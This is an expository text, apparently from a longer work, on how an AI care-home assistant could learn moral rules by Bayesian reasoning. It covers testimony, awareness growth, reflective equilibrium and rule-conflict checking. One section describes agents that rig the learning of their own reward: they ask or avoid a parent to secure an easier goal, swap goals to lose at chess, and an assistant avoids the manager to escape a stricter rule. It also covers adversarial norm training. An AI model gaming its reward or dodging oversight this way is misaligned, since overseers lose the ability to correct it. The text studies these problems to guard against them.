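| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

An assistant undecided between A and B learns something about the rule from the nurse's feedback but nothing about her reliability. One already confident of A mostly concludes that she is guessing, while one confident of B trusts her more. All three have applied Bayes' rule correctly. But if the second assistant is confident of A only because it spent its first week with one mistaken colleague, it will now discount an accurate nurse, even on questions unrelated to consent.

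In *For whom will the Bayesian agents vote?*, Caticha, Cesar and Vicente (2015) simulated agents that judge issues by weighing five moral considerations and adjust the weights after hearing whether another agent is for or against. When agents received every opinion accurately, experienced ones learned most from opinions that contradicted their own. In another version, 20% of opinions arrived reversed, and agents knew this but could not tell which ones. An agent with a strong view then treated strong disagreement as a probable error and hardly changed its weights. This tendency grew with experience.

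That is sensible if errors are random and the agent's view is well founded. The danger is greater in a program that only approximates the full calculation. The full calculation keeps the probabilities of all the combinations, so if good evidence for B turns up later, the nurse's reputation recovers and her earlier remarks regain their weight. A program that stores only a trust score of 0.22 has no record of why the score is low. If it then uses that score to reassess the remark that lowered it, it counts the same disagreement twice.

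It is better to measure reliability on questions whose answers the assistant can check, such as cases the manager has already settled. If the assistant starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely, and a nurse then gets 16 of 20 right, it should expect her to be right about 77% of the time on similar questions.

This works for learning the home's norm, but there is no agreed set of correct answers about what is morally right, and patterns of agreement cannot replace one. If every nurse were wrong 80% of the time instead of right 80% of the time, and the correct answers were all reversed, the nurses would agree exactly as often as before. The assumption that people are right more often than not therefore has to come from the prior.

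Bad advice can also keep a learner from discovering that the advice is wrong. In the video-game experiments by Colas and colleagues, 11% of the messages people wrote for later players contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the program that received this warning never touched green blocks in the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. Colas and colleagues conclude that such models need a way to judge how reliable advice is. An assistant that is wrongly told that a resident wants no contact with her son has the same problem, because it will never put through the call that would correct the mistake.

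### What agreement can show

If moral agreement is evidence, it might bear on whether a moral claim holds for everyone (universalism) or only relative to some group or outlook (relativism). Ayars and Nichols found that participants were more likely to treat a claim as universally true if they learned that the vast majority accepted it than if a bare majority did. Even participants who rejected universalism regarded highly unusual positions as mistaken.

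A calculation shows when the inference is reasonable. Suppose that people judge universal claims correctly 90% of the time, and that these claims are as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that if a claim holds only relatively, the number of people out of ten who accept it is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten. If nine of ten accept a claim, this favours universalism by about 2 to 1, and if five of ten accept it, this favours relativism by about 60 to 1. Wide agreement is weak evidence because ten people may share an outlook. An even split seems much more informative, but only because we assumed that people are right 90% of the time. If a question is so hard that people do little better than guess, universalists should expect even splits too.

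Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, show how a belief in universalism can produce the agreement that seems to support it. In their simulations, 1,000 people each accept or reject a claim and sometimes sample the opinions of ten others. Universalists think there is one correct answer, so they take a minority view to be probably wrong and switch if they estimate that at least 70% of people disagree with them. Relativists keep their opinion unless a strong enough consensus first turns them into universalists. Populations that began wholly universalist quickly became unanimous unless the initial split was almost exactly even. Wholly relativist populations became unanimous only if one side started with roughly a two-thirds majority.

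Universalism therefore helps people coordinate, although Sytsma and colleagues found that it can entrench inequalities and eliminate diversity. It also makes agreement harder to interpret for an assistant that arrives after people have converged. A thousand people who now agree may have started divided 54 to 46, so nearly half of them may hold the view only because they copied the majority.

People who call a moral claim universal may not be reporting evidence for it. Moss (2025) presents an account on which calling a moral claim objective signals that the speaker will not tolerate disagreement. On that account, a nurse who says that telling the son was "just wrong, full stop" may be showing how firmly she holds her view rather than what she knows.

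A whole community can be wrong about a moral question, and gathering independent reports from its members does not solve this problem. Nurses may each think carefully about consent and still make the same mistake, because they trained at the same college or because the practice suits them all. If the assistant allows for such shared errors, its confidence has a limit, like the 0.7 in the first section, however many nurses it asks. To become more confident, it needs to ask people who do not share the nurses' training or interests, above all the residents. Polling more people also does not make their verdicts on different questions consistent, a problem that a later section discusses.

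### Fixing some principles in advance

People may also deliberately teach a program bad rules. Olson and Forbus (2023) defend against this in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* by giving the learner five moral axioms that no testimony can change. Four forbid harming people, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others.

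The program first checks whether an axiom settles the case. If an action is a special case of a forbidden action, the program concludes that it is forbidden too. For example, its general knowledge implies that kicking a dog is a way of harming somebody, so it concludes that kicking a dog is wrong, however many people recommend it. The program uses testimony only if no axiom settles the case. It combines testimony using Dempster–Shafer theory, a relative of Bayesian probability that needs no prior and lets a learner leave some of its belief uncommitted.

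Olson and Forbus trained the program in an "Inverted World", where every instruction reversed the usual one. For instance, trainers told it that people should hit one another and eat with their fingers. Olson and Forbus compared the program with a version that had no axioms.

| Cases | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases (34) | 28 | 0 |
| Conventions, such as table manners (75) | 74 | 75 |

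For conventions, "correct" means that the program adopted the Inverted World's version, which is harmless. All six moral failures were among the seven cases that fell under the duty to help. The program got all 27 cases that fell under a prohibition right. A prohibition on harming rules out every particular way of harming, but a duty to help does not require a person to help in every possible way. The program therefore could not infer that anybody ought to share, and it accepted the trainers' claim that people should not.

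The test was somewhat favourable to the axioms because Olson and Forbus used their own principles to classify cases when earlier studies disagreed about whether they were moral or conventional. They also added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand.

The one convention that the program failed to learn shows the drawback of a fixed axiom against harm. The program found a link between talking back to a teacher and harm, so it treated talking back as wrong whatever anybody said. A care-home assistant could make the same error with more serious results. If it classified upsetting news as harm, it would refuse to tell a daughter that her mother was dying, even though the mother had asked it to, and the nurses' objections would have no effect. The axiom might be sound and the classification mistaken, so a builder who fixes the axiom should at least leave the classification open to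 correction.

In Bayesian terms, an axiom is a principle with a prior of exactly 1, and no evidence can lower that. A prior of 0.999 leaves room for correction, but five apparently independent reports against the principle, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, would bring it down to about even odds, and a hostile person can easily create five accounts. The earlier calculation about copying offers another defence. Hostile trainers usually work together, so an assistant that suspects a common source should count their reports as little more than one report. That protects it from a coordinated attack while still letting it learn from people who have separately noticed that a principle is wrong.

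### Why a learner cannot plan to be persuaded

An assistant that updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect to push its beliefs in a particular direction by choosing whom to ask. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.8 and consults a nurse who is right 80% of the time. It expects her to endorse B with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which would raise B to about 0.94, and to reject B with probability 0.32, which would lower it to 0.5. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8, the same as the assistant's initial probability.

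This holds for any question and any set of answers:

Σ P(answer) × P(B | answer) = Σ P(B and answer) = P(B)

A coherent Bayesian can expect to become more certain, but not more certain of B in particular. If it knew that the next piece of evidence would favour B, it should already have raised B's probability.

The assistant can't strengthen its belief in a rule by asking someone it knows will support that rule. If one nurse always says that staff should answer relatives' questions, her answer has a probability of 1 under every rule, so it changes nothing. This holds only if the assistant accounts for how it chose her. If it picks her for her opinions and then treats her as a typical member of staff, it can steer its beliefs toward any conclusion it chooses. The same is true if it asks leading questions and takes the replies at face value.

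### When the reward depends on what the learner learns

The result above concerns a learner whose only goal is accuracy. An assistant that acts has other goals too, and its builder may let feedback determine them, for example by rewarding the assistant for following whichever rule the staff confirm. Answering every question takes less effort than finding each resident and asking for consent, so the assistant would score higher if the staff confirmed rule C.

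*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with.

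They trained simple agents on a small grid with a parent at either side, money above and a stethoscope below. Each step cost 0.1.

- When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money. It already knew her answer, but it could count the money as its goal only after hearing it. The detour reduced its score from 9.9 to 9.5.
- When both parents would say "doctor", the agent asked neither. It remained officially undecided between the two goals and took the money, which gave it an expected score of 4.9 by its own reckoning. By the goal its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1, when it could have had 0.9.

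A care-home assistant with the second agent's incentives would avoid the manager whenever it suspected that she would insist on consent.

Even if a learner's actions must leave its expected goal unchanged, as Bayes' rule does for beliefs, the learner may still switch to a goal that is easier to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues show this with an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. White and black are each still the goal half the time, so the expected goal is unchanged. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

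The condition that removes the incentive is stronger. Facts that the agent cannot affect must settle what the right goal is, so that its actions can only help it discover them:

P(goal | what the agent has seen) = Σ over possible worlds P(goal | world) × P(world | what the agent has seen)

Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with an envelope that contains the agent's goal. If somebody wrote the goal an hour ago, the agent can only find out what the goal is, but if somebody will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own instead. The goal can also be defined as whatever that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the person would have written.

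For the care home, the simplest version rewards the assistant for following the rule that staff accepted the day before it arrived. The assistant then gains nothing by persuading a nurse to accept rule C, because the nurse's new opinion is no longer evidence of the old rule. However, it will also ignore a change that staff make for good reasons a year later. The reward could instead be for following the rule that staff would hold by then if the assistant had not influenced them. That would allow for such changes, but nobody can observe that rule, so the assistant would have to estimate it.

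Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so anyone building an uninfluenceable one has to settle a great deal rigorously beforehand. A manager who wants to be able to correct the assistant at any time may have to accept that it will have some incentive to influence her. She can give it fewer opportunities to do so by choosing herself when to review its rules and whom to consult, and by keeping it out of the discussion.

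## Revising principles and adding new ones

Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so evidence for a moral rule that the learner has not considered cannot make that rule more probable. The evidence instead raises the probability of whichever considered rule fits it best, which may be a bad one.

Suppose the care-home assistant has watched the staff for some months. It assigns probability 0.90 to rule B (do not tell relatives health details unless the resident has agreed), 0.02 to rule A (never tell them) and 0.08 to the rule that staff may tell relatives anything. Every resident in the cases it has seen could decide for herself. Then, on two occasions, a nurse talks to the son of a resident with advanced dementia about his mother's health. Years ago she named him as the person to inform, but the builder's definition of agreement requires her to agree to particular disclosures,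 and she can no longer do that. Colleagues overhear both conversations and nobody objects.

With the same likelihoods as in the first example (0.2 for silence after a breach and 0.95 otherwise), the two silences raise the probability of "staff may tell relatives anything" from 0.08 to 0.66. The staff are probably following rule B with a second exception, for a person the resident named in advance. Because the assistant has never considered that rule, it concludes that consent doesn't matter.

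### Ways to add a rule

Awareness growth occurs when a learner starts to consider a possibility that was not in its hypothesis space. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, distinguishes two forms. In refinement, the learner splits a possibility it already had, for example by dividing "the resident agreed" into spoken and written agreement. In expansion, it adds a possibility that lay outside all the old ones. Both forms require new probabilities that Bayes' rule does not supply.

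The builder could prepare for this by reserving some probability for "none of these". Suppose the reserve starts at 0.05, taken from rule B. To update it, the assistant needs the probability of silence under a rule that nobody has thought of yet. If the builder guesses 0.5, the two silences raise the reserve to 0.10, which might prompt the assistant to look for a new rule. If the builder guesses 0.2, the reserve falls to 0.02 and the assistant has no such prompt. Vallinder reports the standard objection that a learner should not have to assign a probability to a proposition it does not understand.

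A different proposal, known as reverse Bayesianism, keeps the old ratios. For any two old candidates X and Y,

new P(X) / new P(Y) = old P(X) / old P(Y)

If the new rule receives 0.2, the assistant multiplies every old probability by 0.8, which keeps the ratios between them the same. But the formula does not justify giving the new rule 0.2 rather than 0.02, and keeping the ratios can give absurd results. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew discusses a counterexample by Anna Mahtani. A guest hears somebody singing in a flat's shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant she knows of. She then realizes there may be another tenant. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" used to be equally probable. If she keeps that ratio, she must give zero probability to the other tenant being the singer.

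*Awareness revision and belief extension* tries to repair the proposal by dividing the change into two stages. The learner first works out which new propositions correspond to which old ones, then assigns probabilities. The assistant needs the first stage too, because once it knows that residents can name somebody in advance, "the resident has agreed" may no longer mean what it meant in the old rule B.

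The assistant can also start afresh by giving every rule on the longer list the prior it would have had at the beginning, then applying Bayes' rule to all the evidence on record. In the toy grammar from the section on candidate rules, "a person the resident named in advance" becomes a fifth possible condition, and an extra exception now divides a rule's prior by ten. The new rule predicted all the evidence before the two conversations exactly as well as B did, so its probability at that point is a tenth of B's.

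| Rule | Before the two conversations | After, without the new rule | After, with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: never tell relatives | 0.02 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| B: only if the resident has agreed | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Staff may tell relatives anything | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| B, with an exception for a person named in advance | not considered | not considered | 0.43 |

With this method, the new rule's probability depends only on its prior and the evidence. It works only if the assistant has kept a record of what it observed, not just its latest probabilities. The prior must also be based on something other than the two conversations. Otherwise, a learner could invent a rule to fit each surprise and give it a high prior.

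Starting afresh can change the old ratios. A began 8 to 1 ahead of B when the grammar had four conditions, and begins 10 to 1 ahead with five, although the assistant has learned nothing that bears on A or B. A builder who wants to keep the old ratio has to set it by hand.

### How far the arguments for Bayes' rule reach

Philosophers defend Bayes' rule with several arguments. Some show that a learner who breaks it will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens, and others that it can expect less accurate beliefs. Pettigrew took six of these arguments, which all support the same response to new evidence, and applied each to awareness growth. There they support three different responses:

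- Two of the arguments compare plans for updating by how well the learner expects each plan to turn out. They put no limit on the new probabilities, because a learner cannot estimate the results of a plan for some new possibility without already considering that possibility.
- Two require the learner's present probabilities to be a weighted average of those its plan might lead to. Almost anything passes this test, since a bizarre response to one new possibility can balance an equally bizarre response to another.
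- Two ask which new probabilities look best from the standpoint of the old ones. In cases of refinement they tell the learner to keep its old probabilities. In cases of expansion they too put no limit on the new ones.

Even the advice to keep the old probabilities applies only while the learner still trusts them. Pettigrew imagines someone who assigns a probability of one third to each of a friend's possible political positions, liberal, centrist and conservative, and then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. She may reasonably decide that, had she known this, she would have assigned a quarter to each of the four positions. That raises the probability of "liberal" from a third to a half without any evidence about the friend. New evidence seldom undermines a person's trust in her prior this way because, unlike a new possibility, it is usually something she had already considered she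 might receive.

Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains how an agent responds to awareness growth much less than how it responds to evidence. A builder therefore can't justify the 0.43 in the table by saying the assistant is Bayesian. The builder chose a method for adding rules, and another defensible method would have produced a different number.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox theory. The usual complaint is that orthodox Bayesianism could handle awareness growth only with "none of these" propositions, and that such propositions are defective. De Canson argues that this complaint fails, and that growing awareness consists in becoming able to discern more. On this view every case is a refinement. The assistant already gave some probability to "some other rule", and it has now learned to tell one part of that from the rest.

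If de Canson is right, Pettigrew's last two arguments apply whenever the learner still trusts its prior. The new rule can then get probability only from the reserve, so with a reserve of 0.10 it starts with at most 0.10, compared with 0.43 after a fresh start. A builder who takes this view should set aside a large reserve, because its size limits how quickly the assistant can give a new rule substantial weight.

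### Reflective equilibrium

New rules often come from thinking rather than from watching others. The manager might notice what her verdicts on several disclosures have in common, state it as a principle, and then find that the principle gives the wrong answer in another case. If she keeps adjusting the principle and the verdicts until they fit, she reaches reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this requires more than consistency. Some of her beliefs must also support or explain others, so ten consistent but unrelated verdicts are not yet in equilibrium.

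In seeking reflective equilibrium, Rawls set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He also distinguished narrow equilibrium, which a person may reach by removing inconsistencies from her existing views, from wide equilibrium, which requires her to consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

For a builder, the trouble with this description is that it does not say when to give up the principle and when to give up the judgement. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, wrote a version exact enough for a computer to run. A person in their model has a set of commitments, which are the statements she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model scores the two together on three aims:

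- Account: the theory implies her commitments and little else.
- Systematicity: the theory has few principles and many consequences.
- Faithfulness: she keeps the commitments she started with.

The overall score is a weighted sum of account, systematicity and faithfulness, with weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in the main example. The person first picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

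### The manager's two principles

Beisbart and colleagues demonstrated the process on seven abstract sentences. The care home example can give these concrete content. Two are principles: residents control who hears about their health (the control principle), and relatives are entitled to know about a resident's health (the family principle). The other five are more specific judgements.

| Judgement | Control principle | Family principle |
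|---|---|---|
| It was wrong to tell a neighbour without the resident's agreement | implies it | silent |
| It was wrong to tell a son without the resident's agreement | implies it | denies it |
| It was permissible to tell a daughter with the resident's agreement | implies it | implies it |
| It was permissible to tell a brother against the resident's wishes | denies it | implies it |
| The home must tell relatives whom to ask for news | silent | implies it |

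The manager starts with the family principle and the first three judgements. She has not noticed that her principle contradicts her judgement about the son.

To measure account, the model adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or does not imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that she has no view on. It divides the total by seven, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. With the control principle as her theory, the penalties add up to 1.6 and the overall score is 0.982. With the family principle, they add up to 2.9 and the overall score is 0.940. She therefore adopts the control principle as her theory, although she is still committed to the family principle.

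Next she revises her commitments. If she keeps the family principle, the score is 0.993. If she rejects it and accepts everything the control principle implies, she loses a little faithfulness, but account becomes perfect and the score rises to 0.998, so she rejects it. Another round changes nothing, and the process stops.

The outcome reverses if she begins with the family principle and the last four judgements in the table. The principle then fits everything except the judgement about the son, so she keeps the principle and gives up that judgement. In the model, she keeps whichever fits better with her other commitments, whether it is a principle or a judgement.

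The outcome also depends on the weights. In the manager's first example, rejecting the family principle gains 1/49 in account and loses 1/49 in faithfulness, so she rejects it only because account has the larger weight. If the two weights were swapped, the process would stop with the manager still committed to both principles, and so to a contradiction.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops. A person changes her theory or her commitments only if the change raises the score, and in a tie she keeps what she has. She can therefore never return to an earlier state. Since there are finitely many sentences, there are finitely many states, so she must eventually run out of improvements.

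She may still miss a better combination of theory and commitments, because each step changes only one of them and she might need to change both at once to reach it. In 500 simulations with random starting commitments, the process ended at the best possible score (a global optimum) 95% of the time. With random weights instead, it did so 88% of the time. More than one state may also have the best score. Two managers who both start with all five judgements and neither principle could end up with different principles, because the model breaks the tie at random.

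### Larger sets of sentences

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model on sets of 12 to 18 sentences, with a wide range of weights and starting points. They compared the original model with three variants. One replaced the squared penalties with linear ones. The other two changed only one sentence at a time, one using squared penalties and the other linear penalties.

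All four variants usually ended with consistent commitments, even when the starting ones were inconsistent. Results were best when account had more weight than faithfulness. In the linear variants, the change is sharp: the highest-scoring states always have a theory that fits the commitments perfectly when account has more weight, and always retain every starting commitment, including contradictory ones, when faithfulness has more weight.

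The results on global optima were more mixed. The two variants that search all possible theories and commitments at each step usually ended at a global optimum. The two that change one sentence at a time did so less often, and their success rate fell as the number of sentences grew. For all four variants, many global optima could not be reached from the given starting point, and a fairly small share of end states had a theory that implied all the commitments and nothing else. Freivogel and Cacean found no variant that was best overall.

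The weaker results of the one-sentence variants matter because a builder may have to use them. A reconstruction of a well-known philosophical paper on the trolley problem used 25 sentences. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each, so a full search would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at every step. A care home's rules would easily exceed 25 sentences.

### Versions with probabilities

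The model by Beisbart and colleagues gives every commitment the same weight, so the manager's firmest conviction counts no more than a passing opinion. Its list of sentences is also fixed from the start, so it can model a person switching from one listed principle to another but not thinking of a new one.

Vallinder's version addresses both points. Commitments come in degrees, and the person reaches new principles through awareness growth, which Vallinder argues reflective equilibrium requires. Someone who has only judged particular cases has never thought of the principle behind them, so she gives it no probability at all, which is different from suspending judgement on it. Cases can be just as unfamiliar. A utilitarian who first hears of a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five may find that the principle requires something she has never considered.

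Probability theory limits what she can then believe. If a principle implies a verdict, the principle cannot be more probable than the verdict:

P(principle) ≤ P(verdict)

Suppose the manager gives the family principle a probability of 0.7. She then thinks for the first time about a resident who has forbidden staff to speak to her brother, and gives only 0.1 to the verdict that staff may tell him anyway. The principle implies that verdict, so her probabilities are incoherent. She can lower the principle to 0.1, raise the verdict to 0.7 or settle on something in between. All of these are coherent, and Vallinder's account does not determine which she should choose.

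Vallinder suggests that a person who formulates a new principle should at first keep her probabilities for particular judgements unchanged, since those judgements are what the principle has to explain. She can then reflect on the principle and revise those probabilities. She is in equilibrium when her probabilities are coherent and cover both principles and judgements. This condition is weak, because she could meet it while dividing her belief evenly among ten very different principles. Vallinder mentions the possible remedy of requiring that at least one principle have a high probability that would stay high as relevant evidence came in.

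A further proposal, the Optimality Model, separates what a person believes to some degree from what she accepts, meaning what she is prepared to use as a premise. Under this model, she compares comprehensive theories, each of which answers every question she has about the subject, and accepts whatever follows from the most probable one. Because that theory is consistent, her accepted claims cannot contradict one another. If she instead accepted every claim above a probability threshold of 0.75, she would accept two independent claims that each have a probability of 0.8 but not their conjunction, which has a probability of only 0.64.

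For the care home, suppose there are only three complete policies:

- Staff always need the resident's agreement: 0.40
- Staff need it except in emergencies: 0.35
- Staff never need it: 0.25

The assistant accepts the first policy, and with it the claim that telling a relative without agreement is wrong even in an emergency. It gives that claim a probability of only 0.40, because the other two policies, which together have a probability of 0.60, both permit telling in an emergency. When a judgement contradicts a favoured theory in this model, the assistant accepts the opposite of the judgement while still thinking the judgement is probably correct.

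Philosophers sometimes accept an implausible consequence for the sake of the theory they find best overall. In a care home, accepting one could stop the assistant from phoning a daughter whose mother has collapsed. A stricter form of the model helps by letting the assistant accept a claim only if the leading theory is much more probable than the best rival that denies it. If "much more" means at least 1.5 times as probable, the assistant accepts that ordinary disclosures need agreement (0.40 against 0.25) but takes no position on emergencies (0.40 against 0.35).

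### How people revise

People often notice a conflict without stating any principle. Campbell and Kumar (2012) describe one way this happens, which they call moral consistency reasoning. A person sees that she has judged two cases differently, looks for a morally relevant difference between them and cannot find one. She then has to change one of the judgements or keep looking. Internal alignment in the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues follows this pattern, as does May's example of parents who changed their view of same-sex relationships because of their own child.

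The laws of probability show how strong this pressure is. Suppose the manager is 0.9 sure that it was wrong to tell a son about his mother's fall, but only 0.2 sure that it was wrong to tell a daughter about her father's. Her probability that the first was wrong and the second was not must be at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so she should be at least 0.7 sure that the cases differ in some relevant way. If she searches for a difference and her confidence that one exists drops to 0.3, her probabilities for the two judgements can differ by at most 0.3. As before, this constraint doesn't determine which judgement she should revise. She may decide that telling the daughter was wrong too, or that telling the son was fine.

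Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied what people do when a case conflicts with a principle. Their participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle. In two experiments, they considered a dilemma in which the overwhelming majority of people judge it inappropriate to take the action that maximises utility. After this single hypothetical case, participants believed the principle less, and the change persisted, even though the case gave them no new information about the world.

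The inequality above implies this result for people who trust their verdict more than their principle. It is less clear how much their moral views changed. People readily agree that all ducks lay eggs, although they know that males do not. Participants may have endorsed the utilitarian principle in the same loose way, as something true in most cases, and the dilemma may only have made them read it literally. Someone who meant it loosely can replace it with a principle that has an exception, rather than abandon it altogether. If she has never thought of that exception before, she is adding a new candidate principle as well as lowering her confidence in an old one.

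An assistant that asks the manager about her principles should therefore also ask about a few awkward cases before relying on her answers. If she says that relatives are entitled to know, it can ask about the brother the resident has shut out. Her reply may show that she never meant the principle to cover him.

### When the starting point is a prejudice

Suppose a manager thinks that staff should tell the families of foreign residents as little as possible, and that each past decision to do so was correct. Her principle and judgements are consistent, and the principle implies all of the judgements. In the model by Beisbart and colleagues, she could be in perfect equilibrium before revising anything. Critics of reflective equilibrium object to this kind of "coherent fiction".

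Rawls's filter removes some prejudices. It would exclude a judgement the manager made in anger after an argument with a family, or one that saves her the cost of an interpreter. But a prejudice she holds calmly, confidently and without benefiting from it would pass the filter.

Wide equilibrium also requires the manager to test her view against facts and rival principles. Beisbart and colleagues point out that a builder can add background theories to their model and require everything else to be consistent with them. If the manager's view rests on a belief that foreign families do not want news, a survey showing that they do would undermine it, but no survey could contradict her if she simply thinks that those families matter less.

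Defenders also deny that the method is as conservative as critics suppose. Beisbart and colleagues say that this depends on how much weight faithfulness gets, and Vallinder notes that a person might end up rejecting every judgement she began with. So people can move far from where they started, but not necessarily in a good direction. Systematicity counts for more when faithfulness gets less weight, and "foreign families come last" is as short and widely applicable a principle as "all families count equally".

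Awareness growth is more promising. The manager may never have imagined being a patient abroad whose own children cannot get an answer from the staff. If she judges that the staff would be wrong, her verdict conflicts with her principle, and moral consistency reasoning can then lead her to revise the principle. But this works only if her reaction to the new case is sounder than her old ones, and coherence cannot make it sounder.

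The best defence is to claim less for coherence. Starting judgements must have some credibility of their own, and Beisbart and colleagues mention this as one reason to value faithfulness. In Bayesian terms, somebody has to specify how likely the manager is to judge such cases correctly, and her consistency does not determine this. A builder can get evidence about it by running the process separately from the judgements of residents, foreign families and night staff as well as the manager's. If only the manager's judgements lead to the rule about foreign families, the rule probably depends more on her than on the cases.

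## Checking a set of rules for conflicts

The care-home manager at first missed that her family principle contradicted one of her own judgements, although she had only a handful of statements to compare. A home with 30 rules has far too many possible situations to check by hand. A program can search them, but its builder first has to define exactly what it should look for.

### What it means for rules to be consistent

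In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. McConnell (1988) points out in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* that this mirrors the usual test for statements, which are consistent if they could all be true together.

The test is too weak for an assistant. Rule A (never tell relatives health details) and rule C (answer relatives' questions) conflict whenever a relative asks about a resident's health. They still pass the test, because nobody breaks either rule in a world where no relative asks questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences but also tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could do both in a world where clients never lied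 under oath, but that doesn't help her once her client has lied.

A more useful approach is to look for rule conflicts, meaning possible situations in which no course of action obeys all the rules that apply. Hamblin (1972), in *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules*, called these quandaries and distinguished four levels of freedom from them. For each level, the last column of the table gives rules for the care home that reach that level but no higher one.

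| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No conflict can arise, even after somebody has broken a rule | Rule B alone |
| Legislative | No conflict can arise while everybody obeys the rules | B, "give relatives any news you have promised them" and "never promise news" |
| Strategic | Each person can stay out of conflicts, whatever others do | B and "give relatives any news you have promised them" |
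| Minimal | Everybody could act in such a way that no conflict arises | B and C |

If the assistant promises a daughter some news and her mother then refuses permission, it must break either B or its promise. It could have avoided this conflict by promising nothing. It can't avoid a conflict between B and C in a similar way, because it can't stop relatives from asking or make residents agree. Marcus's test requires little more than the minimal level, but an assistant that talks to the public needs at least the strategic level.

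Hamblin also points out that permissions never create a conflict. Suppose a pass entitles its holder to go anywhere on a site but also bars her from the security areas. The two statements are inconsistent, yet she can obey the pass by staying out of those areas. Similarly, if C only permitted staff to answer relatives' questions, the assistant could obey both B and C by saying nothing. So the builder has to ask the manager whether C is a duty or a permission before checking for conflicts.

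Philosophers usually call a conflict between rules a moral dilemma only if neither requirement overrides the other, and some argue that there are no such cases. Suppose the assistant ought to tell the son and also ought not to. If two duties always combine into a duty to do both, it ought to tell him and not tell him. But if nobody has a duty to do the impossible, it can't have that combined duty, so the two original duties can't both hold. People who believe in dilemmas reject one of these two assumptions. The builder can check the rules without settling this argument, because the check only tests whether some action would obey all of them as written.

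### Finding the conflict between B and C

For one resident, one relative and one occasion, three yes-or-no statements are enough: the relative asks, the resident has agreed, and the assistant tells. With an arrow for "if … then", the rules are:

- Rule B: tells → agreed
- Rule C: asks → tells

A satisfiability solver is a program that looks for a way to make each statement in a formula true or false so that the whole formula is true. It can satisfy the formula "B and C" by making all three statements false, which means that nobody asks and nobody tells. Like Marcus's test, this query does not detect the conflict.

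The builder has to separate what the assistant controls, which is whether it tells, from what it doesn't.

| Relative asks | Resident has agreed | If the assistant tells | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | breaks B | obeys both |
| no | yes | obeys both | obeys both |
| yes | no | breaks B | breaks C |
| yes | yes | obeys both | breaks C |

The right query is for a situation in which every available action breaks a rule. Telling breaks a rule exactly when the resident has not agreed, and silence breaks one exactly when a relative has asked. The query therefore reduces to

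asks ∧ ¬agreed

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The solver returns the third row of the table.

To find out which rules are responsible, the builder fixes those two facts and gives the solver B and C again. The solver derives "tells" from "asks" and rule C, then derives "agreed" from "tells" and rule B. This contradicts the fact that the resident has not agreed, so the formula is now unsatisfiable. The derivation shows which rules conflict, and it would use only B and C even if the home had 28 other rules.

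The solver treats every combination of facts as possible unless the builder rules some out. Suppose the switchboard puts through only calls about residents who have agreed. The builder can add "asks → agreed", and the conflict disappears because this rules out the situation where it arises. But if relatives can also walk in and ask at the front desk, the added fact is false and hides a real conflict.

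### Five problems a checker can look for

Rules can also have problems without conflicting. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines five problems in terms of histories. A history records what happens and when, along with the relevant facts at each moment. Let L(R) be the set of all histories that obey every rule in the set R.

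- Contradiction in every case (a "vacuous conflict"): no history in L(R) ever triggers the rule. If the home has both A and C, a relative's question always leads to a breach.
- Conflict in some situations (a "situational conflict"): nobody has broken a rule by the time the rule is triggered, but no continuation obeys them all. Rule C has this problem if the home also has B.
- Redundancy: removing the rule leaves L(R) unchanged. B is redundant if the home already has A.
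- Over-restriction: L(R) contains no history in which the system does something it is there to do. Rule A makes it impossible to pass on news that a resident wants her family to have.
- Insufficiency: L(R) contains a history in which something bad happens. B allows staff to leave a chart open on a screen that visitors can read.

A checker can find the first three problems from the rules and facts alone. To find over-restriction and insufficiency, it also needs someone to list what the system must be able to do and what it must never let happen.

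### The SLEEC language

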